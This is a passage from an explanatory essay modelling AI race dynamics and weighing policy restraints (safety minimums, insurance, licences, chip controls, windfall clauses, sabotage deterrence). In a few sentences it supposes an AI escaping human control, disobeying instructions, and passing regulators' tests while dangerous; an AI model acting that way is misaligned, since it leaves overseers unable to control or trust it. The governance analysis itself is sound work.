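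People may also look for evidence that confirms what they think, especially if nobody can check their forecasts for decades. Scientists who can test their disagreements do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. But no experiment can settle in advance whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

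A developer can choose to hold without believing that the risk is high. Some sceptics in the 2023 experiment considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe far too high. In the simple game, someone who puts the risk at 0.12% will still hold if others do, as long as the loss is more than about 830 times the prize. It may be easier to persuade such a person that extinction would be that bad than that it is likely.

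The participants also said that seeing peers change their minds would be among the things most likely to change their own estimates. A developer that ignores outside critics might therefore listen to its own chief scientist.

### Information about danger and about capability

Learning more about the danger can slow a race, but learning about rivals' capabilities can speed it up. In the two-team safety model, making both teams' capabilities public raised the chance of disaster from 0 to 42%. When one team underestimated the danger, raising its estimate from about a quarter of the true value to 63% cut the chance of disaster from 93% to 21%.

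Unfortunately, a single demonstration often provides evidence of both the danger and the prize. An AI that breaks into a well-defended network shows what it might do if it escaped and how valuable it would be to a government. Suppose such a demonstration raises a developer's estimate of the risk from 5% to 12% but doubles the prize it expects from 1 to 2. Its expected payoff from building alone then rises from 0.50 to 0.68, so it becomes more eager to build. If the expected prize had stayed at 1, the payoff would have fallen to −0.20 and the developer would have preferred to hold.

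An evaluator could reduce this problem by reporting how a system disobeyed its instructions and which safeguards failed, without revealing how its makers trained it or how close they are to the next version. This is harder when the ability itself is the danger, as with hacking.

### Measures that do not depend on persuasion

The next table compares seven ways to restrain a developer that sees no danger at all.

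| Measure | What it changes | Does it work on this developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety rule | Removes the option of skipping precautions | Yes, if someone enforces it |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Raises the developer's own loss, *d* | No |
| Licence or compulsory insurance | Lowers the payoff from building, even if nothing goes wrong | Yes |
| Chip controls | Lower its chance of finishing first | Yes |
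| Windfall clause | Narrows the gap between winning and losing | No, and it would refuse to join |
| Merger or promise to assist a rival | Replaces two projects with one | Only if careful people take charge |
| Threatened sabotage | Lowers the chance that building succeeds | Yes, if it believes the threat |

### A legal minimum for safety

The following calculation adds a legal minimum safety level to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. As before, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and one team believes its AI will be safe whatever it does. Without a law, that team takes no precautions, the careful team chooses a safety level of 1/3, and the chance of disaster is about 93%.

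Now suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.8. The mistaken team sees no reason to exceed that minimum. The careful team's best reply is (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or about 0.87. The mistaken team wins 56% of the time, with a 20% risk of disaster if it does, and the careful team wins 44% of the time, with a 13% risk. The overall chance of disaster falls to 17%.

More than half of this improvement comes from the careful team, which can take precautions that would previously have made it lose the race, now that its rival has to slow down. If the careful team had stayed at 1/3, the law would have reduced the chance of disaster only to 60%. A weaker minimum of 0.5 would leave a 44% chance of disaster, and a stricter one of 0.9 would reduce it to 8%.

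The rule must require precautions that work. Suppose the mistaken team complies only on paper, which slows it down as much as real precautions would, but its true safety level is only 0.4. The careful team would then do no more than the law required, and the chance of disaster would be 40%. A developer that considers the rules pointless has little reason to notice when they aren't working.

A national government could enforce minimum standards on companies by inspecting them, fining them or closing their data centres. The White House accord of September 2026 sets only voluntary standards. A government with a large market could also require foreign companies to comply if they want to sell there, although this would not easily cover models that a company uses only internally.

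No authority stands above states in the same way. If a government is the mistaken developer, it won't impose a strict minimum on its own project. Other governments can offer it a treaty or pressure it through trade, chips or threats.

### Liability, insurance and licences

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but the payment it expects depends on how likely it thinks the harm is. In the simple game, a developer that puts the risk at 5% expects to gain 0.5 by building alone. Damages would have to exceed 10 to deter it, which is more than the loss from the catastrophe itself. A developer that puts the risk at zero would ignore damages of any size. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no courts left to order payment.

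Compulsory insurance avoids the first of these problems, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer must buy cover worth 4 before it builds, and its insurer puts the risk at 30%. A fair premium would be 30% of 4, or 1.2. A developer that sees no danger expects to gain only 1 by building alone, so it would hold. Tan's proposed deposit, which a developer loses if it deploys without a safety certificate, has a similar advantage.

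Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and an insurer that underestimated the danger would charge too little. Liability and insurance could also lead companies to hide near misses, which are some of the best evidence for changing a mistaken developer's mind. Legal protection for companies that report incidents promptly would help. Liability may work better for smaller accidents than for catastrophes, because even a company that doubts the larger danger can see that customers sue.

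Under a licensing system, a developer faces a penalty for building without permission, even if nothing goes wrong. A developer that thinks its AI is perfectly safe can therefore still fear losing its data centre. But it might move to a country with weaker rules. A licence can also give false reassurance if the regulator relies on tests that a dangerous system can pass.

### Export and computing controls

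Controls on AI chips slow a developer down whatever it believes about the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track advanced chips, report suspicious shipments to their allies and verify that owners take obsolete chips out of use. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could also report the chip's location. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend these controls mainly for terrorists and small hostile states, and expect threats of sabotage to restrain a superpower.

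The effect of restricting a major rival's access to chips depends on who is ahead. In the two-team model with public capabilities, suppose the laggard sees no danger and takes no precautions. A careful leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its capability lead. If chip controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader can double its safety level and still be sure of winning, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%.

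But controls can also increase enmity. If the laggard in this model judges the danger correctly, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8 if enmity stayed at 0.5, but safety would stay at 0.4 if the controls also doubled enmity to 1. A rival that cannot buy chips also has more reason to make its own, as China is trying to do, and once it succeeds, the controls no longer restrain it.

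### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this idea to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *k* measure how bad the donations seem to a developer, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

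(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*k*).

Suppose capabilities are public, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 42%. If two teams each pledge half the prize and *k* is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 25%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.58, because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize. If both teams pledge everything, there is no disaster and the payoff rises to 0.80.

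Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from the clause when competition is most dangerous, and that developers rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The winner might still refuse to pay, and Bova and colleagues concede that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

The clause can help with a mildly mistaken team. In the earlier extension, where nobody knows any capabilities, a team that recognised 63% of the true danger cut its precautions, and the chance of disaster was 21%. With effective enmity at 0.28, any team that recognises at least 56% of the danger takes full precautions, so the team at 63% no longer creates this risk.

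If the team sees no danger, however, sharing half the prize leaves the chance of disaster at 93%. The team still thinks precautions are useless and still prefers to win. It would also refuse to sign, since it expects a payoff of 0.84 with the clause and 0.89 without it. In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so a single refusal would block it for everyone.

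### Mergers and promises to assist

Developers could also stop competing by merging their projects, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But if the careful team merges with the team that sees no danger, the result depends on who is in charge. The merged project takes full precautions if the careful team's leaders run it. If the other team's leaders are in charge, it takes none, and disaster is certain.

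OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a looser version of this idea. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Such a promise makes a rival's success less bad for the developer making the promise, and that developer's help might also make the rival safer.

In the original example of the entry condition, a careful developer expects a payoff of −3.4 if it stays out and the rival's risk is 30%. If its engineers could help the rival reduce that risk to 20%, its expected payoff would be −2.6. Entering the race would then be better than helping only if the developer's own risk were below 20%, instead of below 36%.

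It is hard to decide which rivals qualify for help. A careful developer has little reason to help a project that will ignore its advice, since the help could speed the project up without making it safer. Each company can also claim that the other is not safety-conscious enough. A mistaken developer might keep a promise to help a rival if it didn't mind who won, but its wish to win is usually part of the problem.

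### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors argue that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate the other states. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

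A state would begin with spying and could move on to covert interference with training, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres or other assets. To keep this from becoming a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. Their main example of a project worth stopping is one in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

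A developer doesn't have to fear AI in order to fear sabotage. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage stops a project, and let *f* be any further punishment. Building alone then yields

(1 − *m*)[(1 − *p*)*W* − *pd*] − *mf*.

For a developer that puts *p* at zero, this is 1 − *m* − *mf*. If sabotage only destroys the project (*f* = 0), building is still worthwhile as long as there is any chance of escaping sabotage. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues therefore object that the threat may not deter anyone, since a state that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one that loses its project to an attack. With an added punishment of 1 (*f* = 1), the developer holds off if *m* is above 50%.

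The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success would not be worthwhile. Sabotage would probably only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects without halting them. States might therefore have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

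Sabotage that deters nobody can still reduce the danger if it prevents or delays the most dangerous project. A delay helps most if other states use the time for safety research or negotiation.

A state making this threat must also know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may not be able to observe each other's progress well enough to tell. MIRI adds that a developer could move towards automated research in steps so small that none would clearly justify an attack. It would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. An earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

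In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the wider criticism he and his RAND colleagues have made. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to prevent it. They also warn that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

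A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails because the first state to build AGI would win everything, so each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. This is similar to Tan's "suicide region". Both arguments are strongest if the rival is certain to launch when the other side holds back. MAIM is meant to remove that certainty by stopping the rival's project before launch.

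Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these dangers come from the race itself. States would spy on one another and consider attacks even without a policy of deterrence, so agreed warnings and inspections should make a war less likely. They say the threat does not depend on retaliation or on proving who carried out an attack, because it is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. They add that projections usually give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They don't think red lines need to be precise, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

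In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a rival determined to build at any cost. Other states could respond in stages and threaten the riskiest methods most severely. The rival would then have to spend money protecting its data centres instead of doing research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than saying that sabotage would make such a rival stop. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue at all costs against such a response.

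The threat of sabotage may not deter a state that underestimates the danger of AI. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the threat would work only if China preferred the risk of war to American domination, and the United States preferred giving up some AI development to war. But an American government that considered AI an ordinary technology would not see why China would risk war over it. It might dismiss China's warnings as a bluff and treat the first act of sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

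Mazarr therefore proposes mutual promises not to attack AI projects, together with better intelligence, continued investment and stronger defences against AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without one decisive moment. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience instead of trying to win the race or limit its pace.

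Resilience could limit the harm from a mistaken developer's accidents, but it would not restrain the developer and could even encourage building. If better defences reduced *d* from 9 to 4 in the simple game, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%, and a developer that put the risk at 12% would no longer prefer to hold. If AI progress were sudden, there might also be little time to benefit from those defences.

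### When the enforcer is mistaken or self-interested

The government or company that wants to restrain others may itself have misjudged the danger. The unilateralist's curse applies to sabotage as well as to building. If five states could each sabotage a harmless project, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it must, the chance that at least one would attack is 23%. If three of the five had to agree first, it would fall to about 0.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which could support such a rule, though a vote might also block an attack on a project that really was dangerous.

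Chip controls can raise the risk of catastrophe when the mistaken developer is in the country that imposes them. Suppose this developer has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race, a careful foreign rival has a 10% chance if it wins, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 20%. If chip controls raise the mistaken developer's chance of winning to 80%, the overall risk rises to 26%.

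Licences and audits can also protect established companies, which can pay for lawyers and safety staff more easily than a start-up can. A company that asks for strict rules may therefore want fewer competitors, safer ones or both. Having fewer companies would make it less likely that one misjudges the danger. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one developer is mistaken falls from 82% to 29% when the number of independent developers is cut from ten to two. But a protected company can also expect a larger prize. If the prize, *W*, doubles to 2, the threshold for building rises from 10% to 18%, so a company that puts the risk at 15% would switch from holding to building.

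Regulators could limit this effect by basing the rules on how dangerous a system might be instead of on the size of the company, and by paying for small developers' audits. They could also let outside experts challenge the tests that established companies helped to write. A minimum standard that binds the enforcer's own developers as strictly as foreign ones would be safer than controls that only hold back a rival, because it would also restrain the enforcer if the enforcer, not the rival, had misjudged the danger.
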